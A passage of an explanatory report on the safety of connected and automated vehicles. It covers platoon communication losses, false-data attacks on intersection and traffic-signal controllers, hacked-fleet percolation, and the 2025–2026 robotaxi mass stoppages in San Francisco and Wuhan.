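Without radio links, the gap between cars must be more than five times as long. At 30 metres a second, with 4-metre cars that stop 2.5 metres apart, a lane's capacity falls from about 4,400 vehicles an hour to about 1,100, well below the 1,800 of ordinary traffic at 2-second headways. More vigorous control settings would allow a shorter gap but make the ride somewhat less comfortable.

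The cars also need time to spread out. Each gap has to grow by about 77 metres, so the fifteenth follower must drop more than a kilometre further behind the leader. If it drives 10 metres a second slower, that takes almost two minutes. Until then the platoon is string unstable, and braking to open the gaps is itself a disturbance. Traffic behind the platoon has to slow down too.

Ploeg and colleagues proposed a fallback for when messages stop. The follower uses its own radar to estimate how hard the car ahead is accelerating or braking, and its controller uses that estimate in place of the missing data. The estimate comes later than a radio message would, so the gap still has to grow, but by less than with plain ACC. A platoon of three cars could also reasonably keep the short gap and accept the instability for a while, but this would be dangerous with twenty.

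### Crowded channels and late messages

Packing cars more closely puts more transmitters within range of one another. Suppose, in round figures, that a motorway has eight lanes in all, radios reach 300 metres in each direction, and each message occupies the channel for half a millisecond. At 30 metres a second and 2-second headways, a car has about 80 others in range. If each car sends ten messages a second, they take up 40 per cent of the channel's time. With CACC at a 0.6-second gap, nearly 200 cars are in range, and their messages fill the channel. In a jam, with a car every 7 metres, the messages would need more than three times the available time.

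The extra capacity that radio provides therefore uses up the radio channel. Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, mention that dense clusters of vehicles can also overload roadside radio units and cause lost messages.

Cars can save airtime by sending a message only when they have something new to report. In Aguilera and colleagues' model, a car transmits when its intended acceleration has changed enough from the last value it sent, and at least once every 200 milliseconds. This works well in steady traffic, but when a whole platoon brakes, every car has a new value to send at the same time.

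A crowded channel also delays messages. An earlier method could guarantee string stability for this controller only if no message ever took longer than 26 milliseconds. Aguilera and colleagues replaced this worst-case limit with a condition on the whole pattern of delays:

average of tan(γ × delay) ≤ 1 / tan(γ × longest interval between messages).

Here γ measures how sensitive the controller is to outdated data. With their settings, the right-hand side is 0.26. The tangent grows slowly for short delays and without limit as the delay approaches 238 milliseconds, so a few very late messages can outweigh many prompt ones. They checked the condition against simulations of 15 followers:

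| Pattern of delays | Average delay | Longest delay | Guaranteed stable? | Stable in simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 27.5 ms | 55 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential (mostly short) | 34 ms | 180 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform | 90 ms | 180 ms | No | Yes |
| Constant | 180 ms | 180 ms | No | Yes |
| Exponential (mostly short) | 96 ms | 500 ms | No | Yes |
| Uniform | 250 ms | 500 ms | No | No |
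| Constant | 500 ms | 500 ms | No | No |

Meeting the condition guarantees stability but isn't necessary for it, since three patterns that fail the condition were stable anyway. The longest delay alone is also a poor guide to stability. In the table, two patterns with the same longest delay of 500 milliseconds gave opposite results, because one rarely produced a delay that long.

Acciani and colleagues, Razzaghpour and colleagues, and Aguilera and colleagues all treat each loss or delay as independent of the others. This assumption matters more as traffic grows, because a full channel can block many links at once for as long as the congestion lasts. Simulations with independent random losses do not reproduce this common-mode failure, which deliberate jamming would also cause.

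### Braking hard with messages missing

String stability limits how disturbances grow along a line of cars, but it does not guarantee that they will avoid a collision. That depends on the smallest distance between two particular cars during one manoeuvre. Chen and Cetinkaya simulated ten cars travelling at 30 metres a second with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, each sending a message to the car behind every tenth of a second. In their scenario, a crash ahead forces the leader to brake suddenly, and heavy traffic in the next lane prevents the cars from steering around it.

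The tests covered message losses from 60 to 90 per cent in steps of one percentage point, with 100 runs at each step. The smallest distance between cars fell sharply once losses passed 70 per cent. At 82 per cent, about a quarter of the runs ended in a collision, although the controller met the paper's condition for string stability throughout.

Long gaps between messages probably explain why safety drops so suddenly. The chance of losing seven messages in a row is 3 per cent at a loss rate of 60 per cent, 8 per cent at 70 and 21 per cent at 80. In a separate test, Chen and Cetinkaya made the radio lose exactly seven messages after each one that arrived, so a car received a message from the one ahead only every 0.8 seconds. Cars then collided if the time gap was shorter than about 0.7 seconds, though the exact limit depended on the controller's settings.

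Other settings did better but did not reliably prevent collisions. When the cars responded more strongly to changes in the gap, they stayed more than 8 metres apart in a typical run with 80 per cent of messages lost, but a few of the 10,000 runs still ended in a collision. A test of a hundred runs or a short road trial might have missed these collisions.

Losses of 70 or 80 per cent are extreme, and the simulated cars respond slowly, with an actuator lag of 1.5 seconds. Each simulated car also depends on messages from a single sender and lacks the automatic emergency braking that many production cars have. Real platoons could therefore become dangerous at a quite different loss rate. The sharp drop matters more, because a platoon could work well on a fairly crowded channel and then become unsafe, with little warning, when the channel got slightly busier.

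### Why truck makers lost interest

Platooning appealed to truck makers mainly because it saves fuel, since a vehicle close behind another meets less air resistance. Razzaghpour and colleagues cite a study in which a car 25 metres behind another at 80 km/h had 30 per cent less drag, and a car behind two others had 40 per cent less. Eight automated cars drove in close formation in California as early as 1997, and Japan's Energy ITS project later built an automated truck platoon to cut carbon dioxide emissions.

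Daimler's truck division announced in January 2019 that it was reassessing platooning after several years of tests, mainly in the United States. It had found that the fuel savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and that they shrank further whenever a platoon broke up and the trucks had to accelerate to rejoin it. Daimler saw no business case for platooning new, aerodynamic trucks on long-distance routes, and invested in self-driving trucks instead. Peloton Technology, a Californian company focused on two-truck platoons, shut down in 2021.

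Daimler's second reason follows from the need for a fallback. Chen and Cetinkaya use a drag model for light vehicles in which the benefit disappears once the gap exceeds roughly 55 to 80 metres, depending on a vehicle's place in the line. Without radio, the controller above needs a 3.2-second gap, which is 95 metres at motorway speed. A platoon that falls back to a string-stable gap would therefore save no fuel until the link returned, and would then burn extra fuel to close up.

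Fuel saving and safety still conflict, though less, while the radio works. In Chen and Cetinkaya's simulations with half the messages lost, a stronger response to gap errors kept the cars further apart but saved less fuel. The effect on fuel is uncertain because the savings differed by only about 4 per cent between the best and worst settings, while the paper's guaranteed error bound is about 15 per cent.

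European manufacturers carried on for longer. In the ENSEMBLE project, seven of them ran nine test campaigns on test tracks and public roads, and showed that trucks of different brands could form a platoon. This removed one practical obstacle, since a haulier's trucks will often meet only other makes on the road, but it did not resolve Daimler's objection about cost. The 2025 and 2026 research described here still addresses an earlier question, how much lost or late data a platoon can tolerate, and does so in simulation.

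## What can a false message or a hijacked vehicle do?

A car can notice when it stops receiving radio messages and widen the gap to the vehicle ahead, but a false message gives no such warning because it looks like the messages the car expects. The sender's motive affects which defence works. A driver who lies to save time will stop if lying leaves them worse off, but someone who wants to cause a jam will not. An intruder who breaks into a system shared by many vehicles can stop them all without deceiving a coordinator.

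### Lying to get ahead

A reservation system relies on each car to report when it wants to cross. In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) asked whether a self-interested car would report that time truthfully. In their model, two cars want to use the same junction, and the one that reports the earlier time goes first. Each car aims to cross as close as possible to its preferred time, and being early is as bad as being late. Cars must cross at exactly the time they are given, so a car cannot claim an early time and then cross later.

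If the preferred times are far enough apart, both cars report them truthfully. Otherwise, at least one car can usually gain by reporting a false time. Suppose each crossing takes 4 seconds, and car A prefers to cross at second 10 and car B at second 11. If both report truthfully, A crosses at 10 and B at 14, which is 3 seconds late. If B claims 9 instead, it crosses first, 2 seconds early, and A has to wait until 13. A can prevent this by claiming 8 and crossing first. B then does best to cross at 12, and neither car can do better by changing its claim. Together they are still 3 seconds off their preferred times, but the manager now has false information. Several such outcomes are possible, so cars that wrongly predict each other's claims may do worse.

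Sayin and colleagues propose a go-between that collects the cars' preferences and submits times on their behalf. They describe it as strategy-proof, meaning no car gains by lying to it, but their analysis covers only two cars.

Drivers have more reason to lie when priority depends on something only they know. Some designs favour cars with a high value of time, the amount their occupants would pay to save an hour. Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, point out that a roadside controller cannot check this figure. They simulated a junction with three lanes on each of its four approaches and had one car misreport while the others were honest. When priority was free, the car always benefited from exaggerating. They expect honest drivers to abandon such a system, which would soon work no better than an ordinary junction.

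The proposed remedy is for cars that gain time to pay the cars that lose it. The payment is halfway between the most the gainers would pay and the least the losers would accept. Suppose a change in the crossing order saves one group time worth 10 cents and costs another group time worth 4 cents. The first group pays the second 7 cents, leaving each 3 cents better off than under the old order. A driver who exaggerates the value of their time now risks paying more for it than it is worth. In the simulation, misreporting in either direction tended to leave a car worse off.

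Lin and Jabari also simulated a car that stopped in its lane to collect payments for giving way. The car ended up worse off at every traffic level they tested, because other cars queued behind it, and its own approach then won priority more often, which meant it had to pay.

These simulations do not show what would happen if many drivers lied together. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) instead proves that declaring the true value of time is the best strategy in certain auctions where cars bid for access. However, the money from an auction usually goes to the operator, not to the delayed drivers. Lin and Jabari found that when traffic was light, drivers were worse off on average under one common type of auction than under first come, first served.

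A private car could pose as an ambulance to use the emergency priority in Dresner and Stone's design. A digital certificate issued only to real emergency vehicles could prevent this, but payments would not. The certificate shows what a vehicle is, so it is much less useful against lies about where the vehicle is or what it is about to do.

### One false position at a traffic light

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, measured how much harm such a false message could do in I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG sets the timing of ordinary traffic lights using the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. It had cut total delay by 26.6 per cent in tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California.

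The American plan for these broadcasts requires each car to sign its messages with a certificate issued beforehand, which receivers check before acting. Chen and colleagues assumed this works perfectly. Their attacker controls one vehicle with a valid certificate and can falsify only the position and speed it reports, so the false messages pass the signature check.

They ran the I-SIG software on simulated traffic. With its default settings, false data from the single vehicle increased total delay by up to 68.1 per cent. Compared with a junction without I-SIG, the delay was

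(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) = 1.23,

so the junction was about 23 per cent worse off than if the city had never installed the system.

One vehicle can matter this much, even though I-SIG typically plans for more than 100, because the system plans only two stages of the lights ahead. Its developers set that limit because it has only 5 to 7 seconds to make each plan and roadside computers are slow. The last car to arrive could therefore determine the whole plan. Planning five stages ahead largely solved this when every car had a radio. When some cars lack radios, the software has to estimate where they are from the reports of cars that have them. A false report can then make it plan for many cars that do not exist.

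Chen and colleagues next simulated a real junction, using an hour of afternoon traffic they had counted from video. The false data continued for the whole hour. The table shows the average increase in total delay from the most effective false data they tested in each case.

| Cars with radios | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
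| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Longer planning made the mixed-traffic results worse because it let the controller postpone some cars in case a better plan became available later, and the false data could make it postpone the same cars again. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight on. In one run, this jam began after about 19 minutes and kept returning until the hour ended. Of the nearly 600 cars that arrived during that time, about half needed almost three minutes for a trip that normally takes 28 seconds, and 22 per cent needed more than seven minutes.

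The simulation shows what the controller would do if nobody intervened. In a real city, traffic engineers might notice the jam and switch the lights back to fixed timings.

Chen and colleagues recommended faster roadside computers, algorithms designed for mixed traffic, and checks against sensors that an attacker cannot easily control. Judging by the table, faster computers alone would probably be a mistake for now, because the longer planning they allow helps only when nearly all cars have radios. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching that point could take 25 to 30 years.

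The detectors already buried at many stop lines could provide some of the checks, and cameras could provide more. Checking the messages themselves for oddities is less promising, because an attacker can make a false track look normal. Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, worked on detecting such attacks on I-SIG and warned that they could cause cascading failures across a road network.

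### Watching for rogue vehicles

R2IM, the Arizona State University intersection manager that leaves room for a breakdown, has an independent check of this kind. According to Khayatian and colleagues, almost all earlier designs assumed that cars report accurately and follow instructions. R2IM classes a car as rogue if its observed position differs from its expected position by more than a set threshold, whether the cause is a fault or a false report.

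A car can falsely reserve a path straight ahead and then turn left. Cameras can detect this only once the car leaves its reserved path, when it is already in the junction. The wide spacing between cars prevents a collision. The experiments tested R2IM by making cars accelerate or brake unexpectedly, so only the proof supports its protection against false routes.

The manager refuses every new request during an emergency, so a car that repeatedly strayed from its plan could keep the junction closed without hitting another car. R2IM prevents the collision, but it does not stop an attacker who only wants to cause a jam.

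Surveillance can also expose fake vehicles. In a Sybil attack, one sender poses as many vehicles, and a manager that accepted its messages would reserve space for cars that don't exist while real ones waited. In a thesis on the same system, Dedinsky uses separate surveillance of the junction to counter this. The method works only in the area the sensors cover, and cars may make their reservations from further away.

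### False data in a platoon

A false message in a platoon reaches fewer vehicles than one sent to a signal controller, but it could do more harm to each. Chen and colleagues note that false data sent between vehicles can affect at most one lane at a time, while false data sent to a signal controller can affect the whole junction. But cars in a platoon follow closely at speed and react to messages immediately. Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2022) warn in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* that malicious messages can destroy string stability and cause accidents.

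A follower can check part of the information it receives by radio against its own radar, which measures the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. If a message reports that the car ahead is speeding up while the radar shows the gap closing, the follower should trust the radar. However, a radio message is most useful when it reports something the radar cannot yet detect, such as a brake command that has not taken effect or a manoeuvre by a leader hidden behind other cars. The follower cannot check those reports in time. If it waits for its radar to confirm every message, it needs the same longer gap as ordinary ACC.

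Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, try to limit the damage from messages that someone alters on the way between two cars. Each car sends its position, speed and acceleration, along with a second signal that it calculates from its own motion. The calculation keeps switching between settings on a schedule that sender and receiver share in advance. The receiver uses the mismatch between the two signals to estimate what the attacker has added, and subtracts it. They prove that

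lasting error in the estimate ≤ *c* × fastest rate at which the false data change,

where *c* is a constant that depends on the design. The size of the lie does not appear in the formula. If an attacker adds a constant 50 metres to every reported position, the error shrinks to zero. If the added distance grows steadily for ever, the error stays bounded.

In Eslami and Yu's simulations, seven cars followed a leader at 20 metres a second with a normal gap of 29 metres, and every radio link carried false data. When the false data oscillated slowly, the smallest distance between any two cars was 3.6 metres without the correction and 25.9 metres with it. When the false position grew steadily, the smallest distance was 13.3 metres without the correction and 25.9 metres with it. In another test, they compared their method with one that discards the report that differs most from the others. With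 that method, the smallest distance fell to 9.4 metres because all the reports were false, including those it kept.

The guarantee is weakest against sudden false messages. In the simulated design, the proof ensures that an existing error fades at a rate of 0.29 per second, so shrinking it to a tenth takes about eight seconds. The cars follow with a time gap of only 1.2 seconds, so a sudden change could cause harm before the system corrects for it. The method does not guarantee that cars avoid collisions. Eslami and Yu leave delayed messages, lost messages and tests on real hardware to later work.

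The method also seems to depend on an honest sender. A hijacked car could calculate both signals from the same invented motion, and the receiver would find no mismatch. Message signing already detects most tampering with messages between two honest cars, so the method would help most if an attacker had stolen a car's signing key but did not know the shared schedule. To guard against a hijacked car, the follower still needs its own sensors and enough distance to react to what they detect.

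### One intrusion, many stopped cars

All these attacks involve false data about traffic, but an intruder who reached a carmaker's or fleet operator's servers might be able to stop the vehicles directly, which would be a common-mode failure. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines what would happen to traffic in Manhattan if many cars suddenly stopped.

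In a simulation of a three-lane road, a random selection of cars stopped at the same time and the others tried to drive around them. Across the conditions tested, traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of runs and moved slowly in the rest. The result depended on how many cars had stopped per kilometre, and hardly at all on how many others were on the road.

The explanation is percolation, in which scattered obstacles happen to connect into a barrier from one side of a system to the other. An ordinary jam takes time to build up behind an obstacle, but a barrier of this kind blocks the road immediately. On a two-lane road, it takes only two stopped cars, one in each lane, too close together for another car to weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set that distance at 14 metres. If *n* cars stop at random places in each lane, then

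chance that the road is blocked = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*²),

where *p* is the chance that any one pair is too close. On a one-kilometre road, *p* is about 0.028. With six stopped cars in each lane there are 36 pairs, and the chance of a blocked road is about 64 per cent. A third lane reduces it to about 15 per cent, because three cars now have to line up.

They then applied the general formula to a map of Manhattan. They blocked streets at random, with a probability that depended on each street's length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another. As the number of stopped cars rose, small areas were cut off first. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, or one every 77 metres, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size. That is about 10 per cent of the cars that would fit on the streets, or 30 per cent of those present in moderate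 traffic. Access to hospitals and fire stations stayed nearly complete up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, then fell steeply.

Smaller attacks could still block a neighbourhood. With 2,500 stopped cars, the city as a whole stayed connected, but in one random trial they blocked more than 70 per cent of the roads just south of Central Park.

The model describes only the first moments after the cars stop. It leaves out the queues that form behind them, as well as tow trucks and people pushing cars aside. In a separate simulation of a Manhattan-like grid, traffic slowed well before the network broke up. The model scatters stopped cars at random, whereas real cars bunch at traffic lights. It also treats every single-lane street as blocked as soon as any cars in the city stop, which exaggerates the effect of a small attack. The threshold of 13 is therefore a rough estimate, but the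 sharp change near it follows from the geometry and is more reliable.

Vivek and colleagues recommend dividing vehicles among separate communication networks. If 20 networks each served 5 per cent of a city's connected cars, a successful attack on one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of breaking up the street network. By contrast, each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. An attack that stopped all the cars from one of these makers at rush hour would have more than a 40 per cent chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network, and an attack on two of them would have more than a 95 per cent chance. Separate networks help only if they have no shared weakness, such as the same software or the same supplier's servers.

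Robotaxi fleets are still too small to cause this kind of city-wide break-up. Miller (2026) reported a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. If that many cars were spread evenly over 14 cities, an intruder who stopped them all at once would stop fewer than 300 in each. They could block a neighbourhood if many of them were there at the time, but the model suggests that breaking up a city's street network would take far more. Privately owned cars are the larger risk, since more than 40 million in the United States had internet connections in 2019.

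Almost all the evidence about these attacks comes from simulation, though there have been some demonstrations on real equipment. In 2015, two security researchers remotely disabled a Jeep on a highway with a journalist inside, and Chen and colleagues cite a study of working traffic-light controllers whose weak passwords would have let an attacker take control. In 2019, Vivek and colleagues knew of no large-scale hack of vehicles, and as of late 2026 there appears to be no public record of anyone hacking a whole robotaxi fleet. The mass stoppages of robotaxis so far have been accidental.

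## What happened when robotaxi fleets stopped all at once?

A power cut, a lost data connection and a fireworks crowd led to the three main robotaxi stoppages of 2025 and 2026. Each time, many cars had the same problem at once, and the help that works for one stuck car could not keep up with dozens or hundreds.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and it waits at the junction until someone answers.

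Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park cars or return them to their depots. Most service resumed the next day.

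Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the state defines as stops of two minutes or more that a car cannot end without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stoppages, and one car can have several.

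The cars were mostly able to drive through the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first detailed account, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have had no long stop. The weak point was the confirmation step, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment and says worked well in smaller outages.

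The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the volume of requests to those staff. If Waymo is right, waiting for a late answer may have been worse for traffic than losing the connection, because a Waymo car that loses contact is meant to drive on until it can pull over safely.

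Stationary cars got in the way of emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it. Another Waymo car completely blocked a street that a fire crew needed. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first warned robotaxi companies to avoid that area. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes.

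Waymo's phone line for emergency services also jammed. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. The city had a smaller version of this problem on 8 June 2025, when five calls to the line, lasting 38 minutes in total, brought no effective response.

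SFMTA cautions that nobody can fully separate the harm the cars did from the harm the blackout did. City records list 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended rides, because ending the service did not clear cars that were already stuck. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks collected 62 of the stuck cars, a company spokesman said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

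Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. A car with permission to cross still can't move if the car ahead of it is waiting for permission.

Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also sets off an internal alert so staff can respond earlier. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a large crowd could produce a surge of requests about something else.

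### How a backlog stops a fleet

Suppose that 40 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 80 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car in a fleet of 800 sends a request every 40 minutes, which makes 20 a minute for the whole fleet, and the assistants are busy a quarter of the time. In a blackout, each car sends one every 4 minutes. The fleet then sends 200 a minute, and the backlog grows by

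200 − 80 = 120 requests a minute.

If requests kept coming at that rate, 600 would be waiting after five minutes, and the newest would take seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant.

In practice the growth slows down, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send new requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can clear:

cars moving = 80 requests a minute × 4 minutes = 320.

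The other 480 cars are stopped in the street, and each waits 480 / 80 = 6 minutes for its answer. The table shows what happens when one of the figures changes.

| Cars in fleet | Assistants | Time between a moving car's requests | Cars moving | Cars standing | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 4 min | 320 | 480 | 6 min |
| 1,600 | 40 | 4 min | 320 | 1,280 | 16 min |
| 800 | 80 | 4 min | 640 | 160 | 1 min |
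| 800 | 40 | 8 min | 640 | 160 | 2 min |

With these figures, 40 assistants can support about 3,200 cars on an ordinary day but only 360 in a blackout. Every car beyond 360 becomes an obstruction in a blackout, so if the operator doubles the fleet, all 800 additional cars end up stopped.

Staffing for an average day works as long as requests for help are independent, because few cars then need help at the same moment. If a fleet averages 20 independent requests a minute, nearly every minute will have between 10 and 30, and a minute with 80 will practically never occur. A blackout makes many cars request help at once. Yet five hours of blackout in a year would raise the yearly average only from 20 to 20.1 requests a minute, so a manager who planned from the average would see no need for more staff.

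Hiring enough assistants for the worst day is expensive. The operator would need 100 assistants to answer 200 requests a minute, but only 10 of them would be busy at any moment on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests costs much less, which probably explains why Waymo concentrated on that. Sharing one large pool of assistants across many cities also helps when only one city has trouble, but it helps much less when a software or server fault affects them all.

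The real numbers in San Francisco must have been different from those in this example. The 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute over 11 hours, which the example's staff could have handled even if every crossing had needed a confirmation. The requests may have bunched together in the early evening, or taken much longer than 30 seconds each. Many may also have concerned the congestion that the waiting cars had helped to cause. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they can add assistants as demand changes, but could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

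### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, in central China, although the roads and traffic lights were working. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said 100 or more cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

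*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 a hundred days after the event, gives the most specific explanation. According to the column, 80 to 100 cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback known as a minimal-risk strategy. The cars stopped where they were, some on Wuhan's ring roads.

Baidu has not confirmed this. By September it had not published the cause or the repair, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although a customer service agent had told one passenger that the network was at fault. If the column is right, this was a common-mode failure, and the cars' fallback response to a communications fault left a hundred of them blocking roads.

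Some passengers were stranded on overpasses and elevated roads for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). According to AP, the screen in one car showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and finally opened the door and walked off. Another passenger told Chinese media that the system cut off his emergency calls and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网, 2026, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*).

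Getting out of a stopped robotaxi is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on an elevated ring road. According to the column, drivers who could not swerve in time hit the vehicles in front of them, and traffic police had to rescue passengers. Police reported no injuries.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. It returned about four months later, in early August, but only in outlying districts. In Caidian, one of these districts, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

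### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Waymo's improvements for blackouts did not help on the evening of 4 July. After a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. One resident said he sat in the jam for two hours. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries.

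Human drivers were stuck in the jam too, and there is no sign that a server or a remote service failed. The robotaxis had a destination, a closing time and limited battery charge in common. A stationary electric car still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If its battery runs out before the road clears, the car blocks the road until a tow truck gets through the same jam.

The fleet operator could have predicted this better than any single car, because it knows how many cars it has sent to a park with few exits and how much charge each has left. It can also stop sending more. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Lurie raised the matter with the state.

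### One defect in every car

A fleet can keep running even when every car has the same software defect. The defect causes a failure only when a car encounters a situation the software handles incorrectly, so the failures may seem unrelated.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Potter describes both cases in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

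The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, disagreed. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. Waymo then also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Its cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

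The wider withdrawal makes sense if the fault is in the software. If three cars enter a closed lane, thousands of others running the same software would probably do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how other drivers would behave. The shared software also leaves the operator with no unaffected cars to keep in service while it works on a repair.

Waymo had already tried to correct this behaviour. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a federal recall report, covering nearly 4,000 cars, that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year, before the November incidents. Other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and junctions where a person directs traffic.

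### Safe for one car, harmful for many

A single car at a junction where the traffic lights are out is usually right to wait, because waiting delays other drivers by a minute or two, while a wrong decision to cross could kill someone. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the difficulty as a choice between caution and keeping traffic moving.

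When cars stop and wait, the disruption to traffic grows faster than the number of stopped cars. In Vivek and colleagues' model of hacked cars on a two-lane road, going from one stopped car in each lane to two makes a blockage about four times as likely. Engineers who choose a fallback by weighing the risks to one car leave out this effect, though the omission matters little while a fleet is small.

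A disaster can raise both the number of cars that stop and the harm each one does. SFMTA noted in its filing that San Francisco has long prepared for a major earthquake, in which broken gas pipes could start fires while damaged roads leave fewer ways in and out. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake.

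Stopping is not always safer, even for one car. On a fast road, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, as the reported collisions in Wuhan suggest. Pulling over first is better, but a car in dense traffic may not have room to do so.

### Crash records and stopped trains

The companies' strongest defence is their crash record. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. By November it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes across its driverless miles and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026).

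These are the companies' own figures. If they are roughly right, the crashes avoided on ordinary days could well outweigh the harm from a few mass stoppages, and taking robotaxis off the road would probably lead to more deaths. But crash rates leave out other harms, such as an ambulance reaching a patient 40 minutes late. An average over millions of miles is also a poor measure of the risk from an event that happens once a year to hundreds of cars together.

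The Bay Area Rapid Transit system and San Francisco's light-rail lines also cut back service during the blackout, police had to direct traffic at junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home. It would be unfair to expect a robotaxi service to run normally on such an evening. Where the cars stop matters more than whether the service continues, because a robotaxi that halts in a junction is in the way of other traffic, including fire engines, whereas a halted subway train is on its own track.

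### What regulators have required since

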